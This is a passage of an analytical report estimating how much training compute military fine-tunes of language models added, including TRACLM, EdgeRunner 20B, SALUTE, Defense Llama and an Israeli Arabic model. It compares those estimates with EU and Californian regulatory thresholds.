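This figure depends most on the number of attempts, and the running time sets an upper limit on it. Ruiz and Sell put the total time for training and data generation at close to 72 hours, which leaves about 46 hours for generation. If they used the same four A100s, the chips could have done at most 2.1×10^20 FLOP in that time, enough for about five attempts for each pair the team kept.

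The Army's Transformation Decision Analysis Center (TDAC) later published a fourth version of TRACLM. Its page, TDAC's *traclm-v4-7b-instruct*, lists the training settings but not the number of tokens or hours. Each update used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The learning rate rose over the first 26 updates, which the settings define as 5% of the run, so there were about 520 updates and 1.1 billion tokens. With 7.6 billion parameters, the estimate is 5×10^19 FLOP. It is slightly high if some sequences contained padding.

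The base model for version 4 is Alibaba's, so the US Army has fine-tuned a Chinese model much as Chinese military researchers fine-tuned Meta's.

In each case, training the base model accounts for nearly all of the cumulative compute. Training Llama-2-7B on two trillion tokens took about 8×10^22 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times the compute the Army added for TRACLM version 2.

### What MilBench measured

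Ruiz and Sell wrote their own test suite, MilBench, and ran it themselves. It has five military tasks, all multiple-choice:

- 577 questions from courses at West Point and the Army's Command and General Staff College;
- 10,000 sentences with a missing word to fill in;
- 30,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows another, paraphrases a paragraph or means the same as another sentence.

The last two groups come from MilGLUE, an earlier collection by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Army. MilBench also includes two public tests, MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The software takes the model's five most probable next tokens, discards any that aren't valid answers and treats the most probable one left as the model's answer.

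| Model | Army course questions | MMLU | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM version 1 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| TRACLM version 2 | 57.7 | 44.6 | 52.2 |
| TRACLM version 3 | 69.9 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.8 | 52.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.3 | 68.1 | 66.0 |

Version 3 has the highest average. It also beat Mixtral, a model with about eight times as many parameters, on three of the five military tasks, which Ruiz and Sell take as strong support for their data and method. The course questions come closest to testing Army knowledge, and Llama 3 8B, which had no special Army training, scored three points higher on them than Version 3. With 577 questions, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, so it is fairer to say the two models did about equally well.

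Mistral-7B-Instruct is the most useful comparison because it and version 3 started from the same base model. Version 3 scored 9 points higher on the course questions, but also 9 points higher on MMLU, which has little to do with the Army. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the general questions in its training data, or from being better at answering multiple-choice questions. Ruiz and Sell don't report results for a version trained only on the 300,000 general pairs, which would have separated these explanations.

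On the MilGLUE tasks, TRACLM version 1 scored at or below the level of guessing on most tests, yet its average implies a score of about 67 on the paraphrase task, slightly above version 3. Ruiz and Sell call this result anomalous and say it needs investigation. They also found malformed items in the tests. Some of the staff college questions came from online study guides, so the pretraining data of any of the base models might have included them.

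Capability gained per FLOP can't be calculated from the scores. Version 3 scored 12 points higher than version 2 on the course questions with a similar amount of training compute, but it also used a newer base model and different data. Version 3's answers contain more fabrications as a conversation nears 4,096 tokens, and some prompts produce the claim that OpenAI created it.

### EdgeRunner 20B and its missing token count

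EdgeRunner AI makes software for running language models offline on laptops and local servers. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, all employees of the company, describe a military fine-tune of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

They report 1.6 million question-and-answer records, drawn from military documents and websites, and ten passes over the data. They give no token total, chip count or running time. The gpt-oss-20b model is a mixture-of-experts model with about 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. The length of a record is thus the main unknown:

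| Tokens per record (assumed) | Tokens over ten passes | FLOP with active parameters | FLOP with all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 billion | 3.5×10^19 | 2.0×10^20 |
| 300 | 4.8 billion | 1.0×10^20 | 6.0×10^20 |
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 3.5×10^20 | 2.0×10^21 |
| 4,096 | 66 billion | 1.4×10^21 | 8.2×10^21 |

The sample questions and answers in the paper run from about 50 to 250 tokens, so 300 is a reasonable middle value with the surrounding prompt included. The last row is an upper bound that would apply if FitzGerald and colleagues counted their 1.6 million records after packing several questions into each 4,096-token sequence, which their wording doesn't quite rule out. Using all the parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of 5.8.

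The middle estimate for the added training equals about 70 hours on one H100 at 40% utilization. Training the base model took about 3,000 times as much compute. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for the 20b model, which puts the 20b model at about 3×10^23 FLOP at the same utilization.

FitzGerald and colleagues ran more than 40 fine-tuning experiments, most with a single pass over the training data. If 21 experiments made one pass and 19 made ten, they would have used about 2×10^21 FLOP in total, roughly 20 times as much as the final run.

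Generating the data took further compute, which can only be estimated roughly because FitzGerald and colleagues don't name the models they used or say how many records were rejected. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from each section, and a third passed, corrected or rejected them. The estimate depends most on the size of these models. If the pipeline processed 2,000 tokens for each record it kept, a model like gpt-oss-120b, with about 5 billion active parameters, would have used 3×10^19 FLOP. A conventional 70-billion-parameter model would have used 4.5×10^20 FLOP, more than four times the training compute.

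### The comparison with GPT-5

The paper's title claims "military task parity with GPT-5", which was among the strongest commercial models when the company published the paper in October 2025. The claim is based on four sets of questions with reference answers. A separate language model, Atla's Selene 1, marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The results below compare the two models at the same reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

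| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

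Seven of the twelve comparisons are ties because the test could not distinguish the models, which is weak evidence that they perform equally. On the cyber questions at medium reasoning, for example, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but with only 142 questions the uncertainty was larger than the gap. EdgeRunner, which runs on a laptop, came close to GPT-5 on the 5,000 general questions, where the measurement is much tighter. It made about 5% fewer errors at medium and high reasoning and about 5% more at low.

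The medic questions are the clearest failure. At high reasoning, EdgeRunner made about 70% more errors than GPT-5.

The questions may also favour EdgeRunner, because the company generated three of the four sets with the same kind of pipeline that produced its training data, though with different prompts. Staff removed overlapping items, and three Army officers checked the questions and answers. But EdgeRunner's model, unlike GPT-5, was trained on 1.6 million records of similar style. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber, from scratch, but it is too small to support a conclusion. The company keeps all four sets private, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

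FitzGerald and colleagues don't report how the unmodified gpt-oss-20b scored on the military questions, so their results can't be used to calculate the military capability gained per FLOP. They compared it with the fine-tuned model on six general tests, where the fine-tuned model did significantly worse in only one of 18 comparisons. The paper shows roughly how EdgeRunner compares with GPT-5, but not how much of its military performance, if any, came from fine-tuning.

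The paper includes a usable experiment on the effect of extra compute, comparing two runs that differed only in the number of passes (one and eight). On the 5,000 general military questions, their error rates relative to the final model were within two percentage points of each other at all three reasoning settings. The standard error was also about two points, so eight times the compute produced no detectable improvement. FitzGerald and colleagues nevertheless recommend five to ten passes.

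Training settings mattered far more. In two single-pass runs on the same data, doubling the learning rate raised the error on those questions from 56% to 128% above the final model's. Adding reasoning text written by gpt-oss-120b increased the compute and made the results worse.

A U.S. Army War College (2026) pilot, also named MilBench, gives some idea of what models can do without military fine-tuning. Panels of military and civilian faculty gave the college's oral comprehensive examination to commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and no examiner failed any of them. The exam tests senior officers' strategic reasoning, which TRACLM and EdgeRunner weren't trained for, but the examiners weren't selling a model of their own.

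### Korean and French models

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), from a South Korean project involving two universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, gives the most complete training recipe. The project adapted Qwen3-8B to US military doctrine and defence news, updating all the weights. The table assumes 400 tokens per example or, in the last stage, 400 tokens for each answer and its question combined. The other quantities are from the paper.

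| Stage | Data | Passes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens of defence text, 10 million general | 1 | 5.6×10^18 |
| First fine-tuning stage | 255,000 defence examples, 939,000 general | 2 | 4.6×10^19 |
| Second fine-tuning stage | 255,000 defence examples, 100,000 general | 1 | 7×10^18 |
| Preference training | 19,000 defence pairs, 273,000 general | 1 | 1.5×10^19 |
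| Total | | | 7×10^19 |

Preference training takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because a frozen copy of the model also has to process the better and the worse answer in each pair. With examples of 200 to 1,000 tokens, the total would range from 4×10^19 to 1.7×10^20 FLOP, compared with 1.7×10^24 for the base model.

Only 28% of the examples processed in the two fine-tuning stages were about defence. Park and colleagues used the rest to preserve the model's general abilities, so a military fine-tune can use several times the compute that its military data alone would require.

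In France, the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France adapted Mistral-7B for a competition, using documents from the armed forces ministry's AI agency. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, collected 60 million tokens of defence text and press articles and kept 80% for training. One pass over the training portion takes 2×10^18 FLOP. Assuming 1,000 tokens each, their roughly 127,000 generated instructions would add about 5.5×10^18 FLOP per pass. One to five passes over both would take between 8×10^18 and 4×10^19 FLOP. They generated the instructions with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so nobody outside the company can calculate the compute used to generate the instructions.

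Smaller projects need even less hardware. In *Democratizing Data*, Johnson and Nam fine-tuned an open model to turn plain-English questions about Marine Corps supplies and maintenance into database queries. They used a single A100, a quarter of the hardware used for TRACLM version 3.

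## Systems known only from announcements and press reports

Scale AI, an American machine-learning company and defence contractor, announced Defense Llama in 2024 without giving its model size, token count or training hardware. If the model has 70 billion parameters, its added training probably took around 5×10^20 FLOP. In the same year, Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was training an Arabic model. One anonymous source put the training text at 100 billion words, which implies roughly 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. That would make it the largest military training run for which any estimate is possible.

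### Bounding a run without training figures

Developers usually name the base model even when they disclose little else, and its size determines the compute needed per training token. At 6 FLOP per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4.8×10^10 FLOP per token, and one with 70 billion needs 4.2×10^11.

The amount of text is harder to estimate, but other projects have counted similar material. The Army publications behind TRACLM came to a little over 80 million tokens, so "military doctrine" in a press release probably means hundreds of millions of tokens, not trillions. Working time limits how many answers people can write. If 100 specialists each wrote six answers an hour, eight hours a day for 100 days, they would produce 480,000 answers. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, one pass of preference training on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 2.7×10^20 FLOP.

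Dates also put an upper limit on training compute, because training cannot start before the base model exists or end after the announcement. The number of days between the two and a guess at the number of chips give the largest run that would fit. This works well for a team with two graphics cards, but for a rich company the limit is usually too high to be useful.

Working backwards from a legal limit often helps because it requires no guess about what the developer did. The European Commission's one-third limit corresponds to training on a third as many tokens as the original developer used. If no army could plausibly own that much text, the run was below the limit, even though its actual size remains unknown. Any estimate of that size is "speculative" on Epoch AI's scale.

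### What Scale AI disclosed about Defense Llama

Scale AI announced Defense Llama on 4 November 2024 as a version of Meta's Llama 3 for American national security work. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company trained the model on a "vast dataset" that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that match Pentagon rules on armed conflict and AI ethics. Users can access it only through Scale AI's Donovan platform, in controlled government environments.

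DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* describes a demonstration the same day in which Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said that models on classified networks had kept refusing questions about warfare. An officer told to seek a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise "will get very upset", he said. His team used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback to set the tone, with examples built from the intelligence agencies' style guides. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a later product page, adds that the company's experts generated training data.

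DefenseScoop reports that Scale fine-tuned the model "over the last year", but Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so Scale could have trained on that base for at most six and a half months. Scale may have spent the earlier months collecting data or experimenting with older models.

Scale has not said which size of Llama 3 it used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, covers versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The Intercept, an American news site, reported that Scale used Llama 3.0, which was released in April 2024 in only the two smaller sizes.

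The Intercept also asked munitions experts about an example on Scale's website, in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a concrete building while limiting collateral damage. The experts found errors in the answer, including a type of bomb that the US does not have, and said the question made no sense without details of the building and its surroundings. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that anyone who proposed using such a model for these decisions would "be promptly laughed out of the room".

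Scale replied that the image did not represent the model's real output and only showed that a customised model can respond to military questions. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". If the company is right, the errors are not evidence about the training. The live demonstration is also weak evidence, because Tadross compared Defense Llama with a model that refused to answer. The difference could mean that the training reduced refusals or that the base model refused less to begin with. Neither would need a large training run.

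### Estimating Defense Llama's compute

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.2×10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version and 6.3×10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Meta reports 3.8×10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The table assumes three passes over the text and H100s at 40% utilization. The last row is calculated backwards from a third of the base model's compute, which corresponds to 5 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

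| Training text | Added FLOP, 8 billion parameters | Added FLOP, 70 billion parameters | H100-days for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million tokens (the Army's collection) | 1.2×10^19 | 1.0×10^20 | 3 |
| 400 million tokens (a million pages) | 5.8×10^19 | 5.0×10^20 | 14 |
| 4 billion tokens | 5.8×10^20 | 5.0×10^21 | 140 |
| 40 billion tokens (100 million pages) | 5.8×10^21 | 5.0×10^22 | 1,400 |
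| 5 trillion tokens processed | 2.4×10^23 | 2.1×10^24 | 60,000 |

The second row is the most plausible because it allows for about five times as much text as the Army's unclassified publications contain. It also fits the only comparable recipe with published quantities, from Park and colleagues, which would take 6×10^20 FLOP on a 70-billion-parameter model.

A shortage of chips would not have kept Scale below the one-third limit. Sixty thousand H100-days is 300 chips running continuously for 200 days, roughly the time between the release of Llama 3 and the announcement. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs $2.2 million to $4.3 million, which a company valued at $14 billion could afford. The obstacle is the amount of text required, since five trillion tokens is about 60,000 times the Army's collection. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers could avoid this problem, but Tadross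 described people supplying the answers they preferred.

Although Meta's figures are reliable, the cumulative compute is in practice more uncertain than the added compute because it depends on which model Scale used. The total is 7.2×10^23 FLOP for the smallest model and 6.3×10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model, both below 10^25. It would be 3.8×10^25 if Scale used the name "Llama 3" loosely and switched to the 405-billion-parameter model after its release in July 2024, but The Intercept's report makes this unlikely.

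### Unit 8200's Arabic model

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* is part of a 2025 investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call and the Guardian. It reports that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from Arabic text, including intercepted conversations of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Intelligence officers would be able to ask the model about particular people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected to the use of highly personal information from people suspected of no crime, and warned that the model's guesses could be used to incriminate them.

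The evidence that the model existed is good. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, had already spoken about it at a conference in Tel Aviv. He described "psychotic amounts" of intelligence material but is not quoted giving a number. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. The army declined to answer specific questions.

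The figure of 100 billion words is weaker because it comes from one unnamed source. The three outlets worked on the same investigation, so their agreement adds no independent support. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the "millions" of conversations that the reporters describe. A three-minute phone call contains perhaps 450 words, so 100 billion words would take more than 200 million such calls. Both claims could be true if most of the collection was other Arabic text, and the source did say that surveillance supplied only part of it. If the collection were only ten million short calls, it would hold 4.5 billion words, and every estimate below would be about 20 times too high.

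At the usual rate for English, 100 billion words is 133 billion tokens. Arabic often takes more tokens per word, because software built mainly for English breaks Arabic words into smaller pieces. The second column assumes three tokens per word. Both columns assume a single pass over the text.

| Model size | FLOP at 133 billion tokens | FLOP at 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.6×10^21 | 1.3×10^22 |
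| 13 billion parameters | 1.0×10^22 | 2.3×10^22 |
| 70 billion parameters | 5.6×10^22 | 1.3×10^23 |

For the two larger sizes, the result is about 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, or 400 to 5,000 times the middle estimate for China's ChatBIT. Almost all of the difference comes from the amount of training text, since a signals intelligence agency can collect a thousand times as much as ChatBIT's dialogues contained, without asking anyone to write or label it. A modest cluster of 128 H100s at 40% utilization could make one pass over the text with the 70-billion-parameter model in two to four weeks.

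The investigation does not identify a base model, and it is unclear whether there was one. According to Sayedoff, existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, so the intelligence directorate decided it had to develop its own program for the spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused to let the unit install its model on an internal offline system. The unit then recruited reservists who worked on language models at large technology companies. This account fits a model trained from scratch equally as well as continued pretraining of an open-weight model on dialect text, which takes less compute to get the same result.

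If Unit 8200 did train its model from scratch, the added and cumulative compute are equal. A common rule of thumb is at least 20 training tokens per parameter, so this collection alone would suit a model of about 7 to 15 billion parameters, which would take about 5×10^21 to 3×10^22 FLOP to train.

If the unit built on an existing model, how close it came to a third of the original training compute depends heavily on that model's age. Meta trained the first LLaMA on about one trillion tokens, a third of which is 333 billion. At three tokens per word, one pass over the Arabic collection would come within 10% of that figure, and a second would go well past it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the same pass would be only 2% of its original training. No other military project with a compute estimate comes near a third of its base model's compute, even when that model is old.

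### CamoGPT and NIPRGPT

Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the US Army's CamoGPT team, told Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, that the team does "not train LLMs" and hosts open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. CamoGPT's added training compute was therefore zero as of August 2025, and its cumulative compute is that of whichever model a user selects. Doyle's team hoped to put more effort into an Army-specific model that would recognise the service's acronyms and doctrine, similar to what another Army centre had already attempted with TRACLM.

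CamoGPT had 75,000 users. If a tenth of them sent ten prompts a day, and each prompt and its answer totalled 2,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 2×10^19 FLOP a day to answer them, roughly as much as the training run for the third version of TRACLM. Neither the EU nor the Californian threshold counts compute used to answer prompts.

The Air Force's NIPRGPT is a similar case, though the evidence is slightly less direct. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes a platform with retrieval-augmented generation, which, like Aiwu, adds stored passages to the prompt. This doesn't rule out fine-tuning, since a developer can do both. But when the service launched, the laboratory behind it was hosting open models without training them and was not using what users typed to refine the models' responses. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department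 of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* calls the service an experimental bridge until commercial tools pass security checks. That gave the laboratory little reason to develop its own model, and nothing published since suggests that it did.

### Training commercial models on classified data

The Pentagon has since moved towards commercial models. By May 2026 it had agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press report *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). Using a model on a classified network adds no training compute.

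In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing training AI models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises an MIT Technology Review report that cited a US defence official. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train a copy of a model on classified data inside an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only rarely. The Pentagon planned to test the approach first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* covers the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither article gives the number of tokens, chips or training hours.

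A later article, Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, refers to "military-tuned" commercial models without explaining "tuned", which could mean further training, written instructions the model receives with every request, or looser safety filters. The Pentagon was then about 90% of the way through replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Changing suppliers would discard any training added to the old model's weights, so the department could reuse the data but would have to pay for the compute again.

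Contract documents released in September 2026 are no clearer about scale. The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes a clause on "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The government blacked out the descriptions of items it added later. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft it rejected. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to the reporters that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

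The only official figure is the $200 million ceiling that the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), set for each company. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that would buy between 1×10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP if the company spent all of it on training. It will not, because the contracts also cover prototypes, briefings and seminars. Spending 1% on training would still buy 1×10^24 to 2×10^24 FLOP, thousands of times the estimate for Defense Llama. The ceiling therefore does little to narrow the range of possible training compute, and this is the only group of military projects whose added compute could plausibly be large.

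The accredited data centre would probably be a tighter limit. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 10^24 FLOP in a month. Training on the classified reports might take much less. One pass over 100 billion tokens takes 6×10^22 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

How a law would count training compute also depends on who does the training. Under the Pentagon's plan, that is the original developer, so the one-third rule would not apply, and both the EU rules and SB 53 would add the compute to the developer's total. For the most advanced commercial models, that total is very probably above 10^25 FLOP before any training on military data.

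## The estimates beside the thresholds

By middle estimates, every military fine-tune with a known base model added at most about 0.03% of the base's training compute, which is at most a thousandth of the amount at which the EU test would treat the modifier as the provider of a new model. Unit 8200's Arabic model is the only project that may have reached an EU limit. If the base model's training also counts, the projects come much closer to 10^25 FLOP, and a military that starts from one of the largest open models can exceed that threshold before any fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether the small amounts of added compute are reassuring.

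### Added compute

The last three columns give the number of times the middle estimate would have to grow to reach each line.

| Project | Added FLOP (range) | Base-model FLOP | Added share of base | Cumulative FLOP | To one-third line | To 10^25 | To 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxin | 3×10^16 (1×10^16 to 5×10^16) | 1.1×10^23 | 0.00003% | 1.1×10^23 | 1.2 million | 330 million | 3.3 billion |
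| ChatBIT | 2.3×10^19 (1.6×10^18 to 1.6×10^20) | 7.8×10^22 | 0.03% | 7.8×10^22 | 1,100 | 430,000 | 4.3 million |
| Aiwu | 0 | 3.6×10^22 | 0% | 3.6×10^22 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| TRACLM version 2 | 2×10^19 (7×10^18 to 2×10^19) | 8.4×10^22 | 0.02% | 8.4×10^22 | 1,400 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 1×10^20 (3.5×10^19 to 1.4×10^21) | 3×10^23 | 0.03% | 3×10^23 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
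| SALUTE | 7×10^19 (4×10^19 to 1.7×10^20) | 1.7×10^24 | 0.004% | 1.7×10^24 | 8,100 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| Defense Llama, if 70B | 5×10^20 (1×10^20 to 5×10^21) | 6.3×10^24 | 0.008% | 6.3×10^24 | 4,200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Unit 8200's model | 3×10^22 (10^22 to 10^23) | Unknown, possibly none | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 300 | 3,000 |

The base figure for Wuxin assumes that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 36 trillion tokens. Version 2 represents the Army's TRACLM series because its base, Llama-2-7B, has a known token count. The other versions and the French defence model added between about 10^18 and 5×10^19 FLOP, so their rows would look similar.

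ChatBIT's developers probably added about 2.3×10^19 FLOP to a model that Meta had trained with 7.8×10^22, or about one operation for every 3,400 of Meta's. They would have needed about 1,100 times as much training to exceed a third of Meta's total, and more than 400,000 times as much to reach 10^25 FLOP without counting Meta's. One server with eight A100 chips could finish the middle-case run within a day, but it would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than 3,000 to reach 10^26.

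Model size roughly cancels out in the share column, so the column mostly compares amounts of text. In the middle estimate, ChatBIT's fine-tuning processed 300 million tokens, while Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion. SALUTE used three times ChatBIT's compute but added a much smaller share, because Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 36 times as much text as Meta used for LLaMA-13B. As developers train base models on more text, a fine-tune of the same size falls further below the one-third threshold.

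### If every estimate were 100 times too low

Even if every middle estimate were 100 times too low, no project with a known base would reach its one-third limit. EdgeRunner 20B would come closest, at a tenth of its limit, followed by ChatBIT at about an eleventh. Defense Llama would rise to 5×10^22 FLOP, which is above the EU's fallback limit of 3.3×10^22. But the fallback applies only when a modifier can't estimate the base model's compute, and Meta's published token count makes it easy to estimate. Defense Llama's actual limit is 2.1×10^24, 42 times higher than the raised estimate.

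An estimate would reach its threshold only if even its upper bound were a hundred times too low. EdgeRunner's upper bound of 1.4×10^21 would then become 1.4×10^23, which is 40% above its threshold of 10^23.

Unit 8200's model would need about 10 trillion words of Arabic to reach the estimated 3×10^24 FLOP, or 10^25 at the top of the range. That is nearly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 in all its languages. The reported figure is 100 billion words, which is more likely too high than too low.

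For most of the other projects, the estimate can't be 100 times too low. Wuxin's chip ran for 11 minutes, so at its full rated speed it could have done about three times the estimated compute. The chips behind TRACLM version 2 could have done less than twice the estimate. EdgeRunner's records could not have averaged more than 4,096 tokens, which caps the run at 14 times the middle estimate. ChatBIT's high estimate is about 7 times its middle one, and even the looser ceiling of 4.8×10^20 FLOP, scaled up from Vicuna's training cost, is only about 20 times the middle one. The estimates for Defense Llama and Unit 8200 could conceivably be 100 times too low, because nobody has published a token count for either.

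Counting work that the laws exclude doesn't change much either. EdgeRunner's 40-odd experiments and a generous allowance for generating its training data would bring the project to about 2.6×10^21 FLOP, still almost 40 times below its one-third threshold.

### What one small laboratory could reach

A military laboratory with a single server of eight H100 chips could perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. Renting the same chips for a year would cost roughly $105,000 to $210,000. This would be enough compute to reach the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but only by pretraining a small model from scratch. Pretraining Llama-3.2-1B, which used 5.4×10^22 FLOP, would have taken the server a little over six months. A billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, so nearly all the text would have to be general and not military.

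The laboratory could also reach the one-third threshold if the base model is old. The server would need about three months of continued pretraining to reach LLaMA-13B's limit of 2.6×10^22 FLOP. This would require 333 billion tokens of text, about 4,000 times the Army's collection. A signals intelligence agency might have that much text, but a doctrine centre would not. The same server would need nearly six years to reach the limit for Qwen3-8B.

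Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, a developer passes the one-third line after generating a quarter as many tokens as the base model's pretraining used. For Qwen3-8B that is 9 trillion tokens, or 1.8 billion answers of 5,000 tokens each, more than 300 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The server would need 11 years at 20% utilization, which is optimistic for reinforcement learning. Cursor's claims about its coding models suggest that a well-funded company can pass the line this way, but a small laboratory can't.

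Reaching 10^25 would take the server about a century of continuous work.

### Counting the base model as well

A derivative's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train its base model. None of the known base models in the table exceeds 10^25, but they are much closer to it than the compute added by fine-tuning is. ChatBIT's cumulative total is about 130 times below 10^25, EdgeRunner's is 33 times below, and SALUTE's is six times below. Defense Llama's is 1.6 times below if Scale AI used the 70-billion-parameter version.

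If Defense Llama's added compute were a hundred times the estimate, its cumulative total would rise by less than 1%. A mistake about which Llama 3 model Scale used would matter much more, since the 8-billion-parameter version took about a ninth of the compute of the model assumed here, and the 405-billion-parameter version took six times as much.

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case of a base model that starts above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates of its training compute, 3.8×10^25 and 4.06×10^25 FLOP, both round to 4×10^25, which is about four times the EU threshold and about 40% of 10^26. Fine-tuning it on ChatBIT's dialogues would add 7×10^20 FLOP in the middle case, or about one part in 50,000. To bring the total past 10^26, a modifier would need another 6×10^25 FLOP, about 26 trillion tokens of further training, and would cross the one-third line after the first 1.3×10^25.

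### The largest open-weight models of 2026

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives the model's active parameters and pretraining tokens, which imply 3.0×10^24 FLOP. The table's estimates for its successor, Kimi K3, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assume between 15.5 trillion tokens, the number for K2, and 36 trillion, the estimate for Qwen3-8B.

| Base model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | FLOP | As a multiple of 10^25 |
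|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 4.6×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 9.7×10^24 to 2.2×10^25 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 |

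The parameter count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, and the count for K3 comes from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models store and retrieve information, calls K3 the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only about a quarter as many as Llama does for each token, so its total compute is probably lower than Llama's.

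K3's training compute was probably at or somewhat above 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26, Moonshot would have had to pretrain it on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, and DeepSeek would have had to pretrain V4-Pro on about 340 trillion. Pretraining alone very probably leaves both models below 10^26, but it is harder to rule out that post-training brought them up to it. If K3's pretraining took 2.2×10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning would have to use about three and a half times that amount to bring the total to 10^26. Cursor has claimed a larger ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, though with less pretraining compute.

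Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the open-weight candidate most likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports Musk's one-word confirmation in February and puts the training cluster at about 200,000 chips. If those were H100s at 40% utilization, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, and a leading run usually takes months. Grok 3 belongs on the list of open models above that level only if xAI has since released it as Musk promised. The licence for the previous model, Grok 2, forbids using it to train other large AI models and restricts commercial use, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Under similar terms, a defence contractor might need separate permission from xAI.

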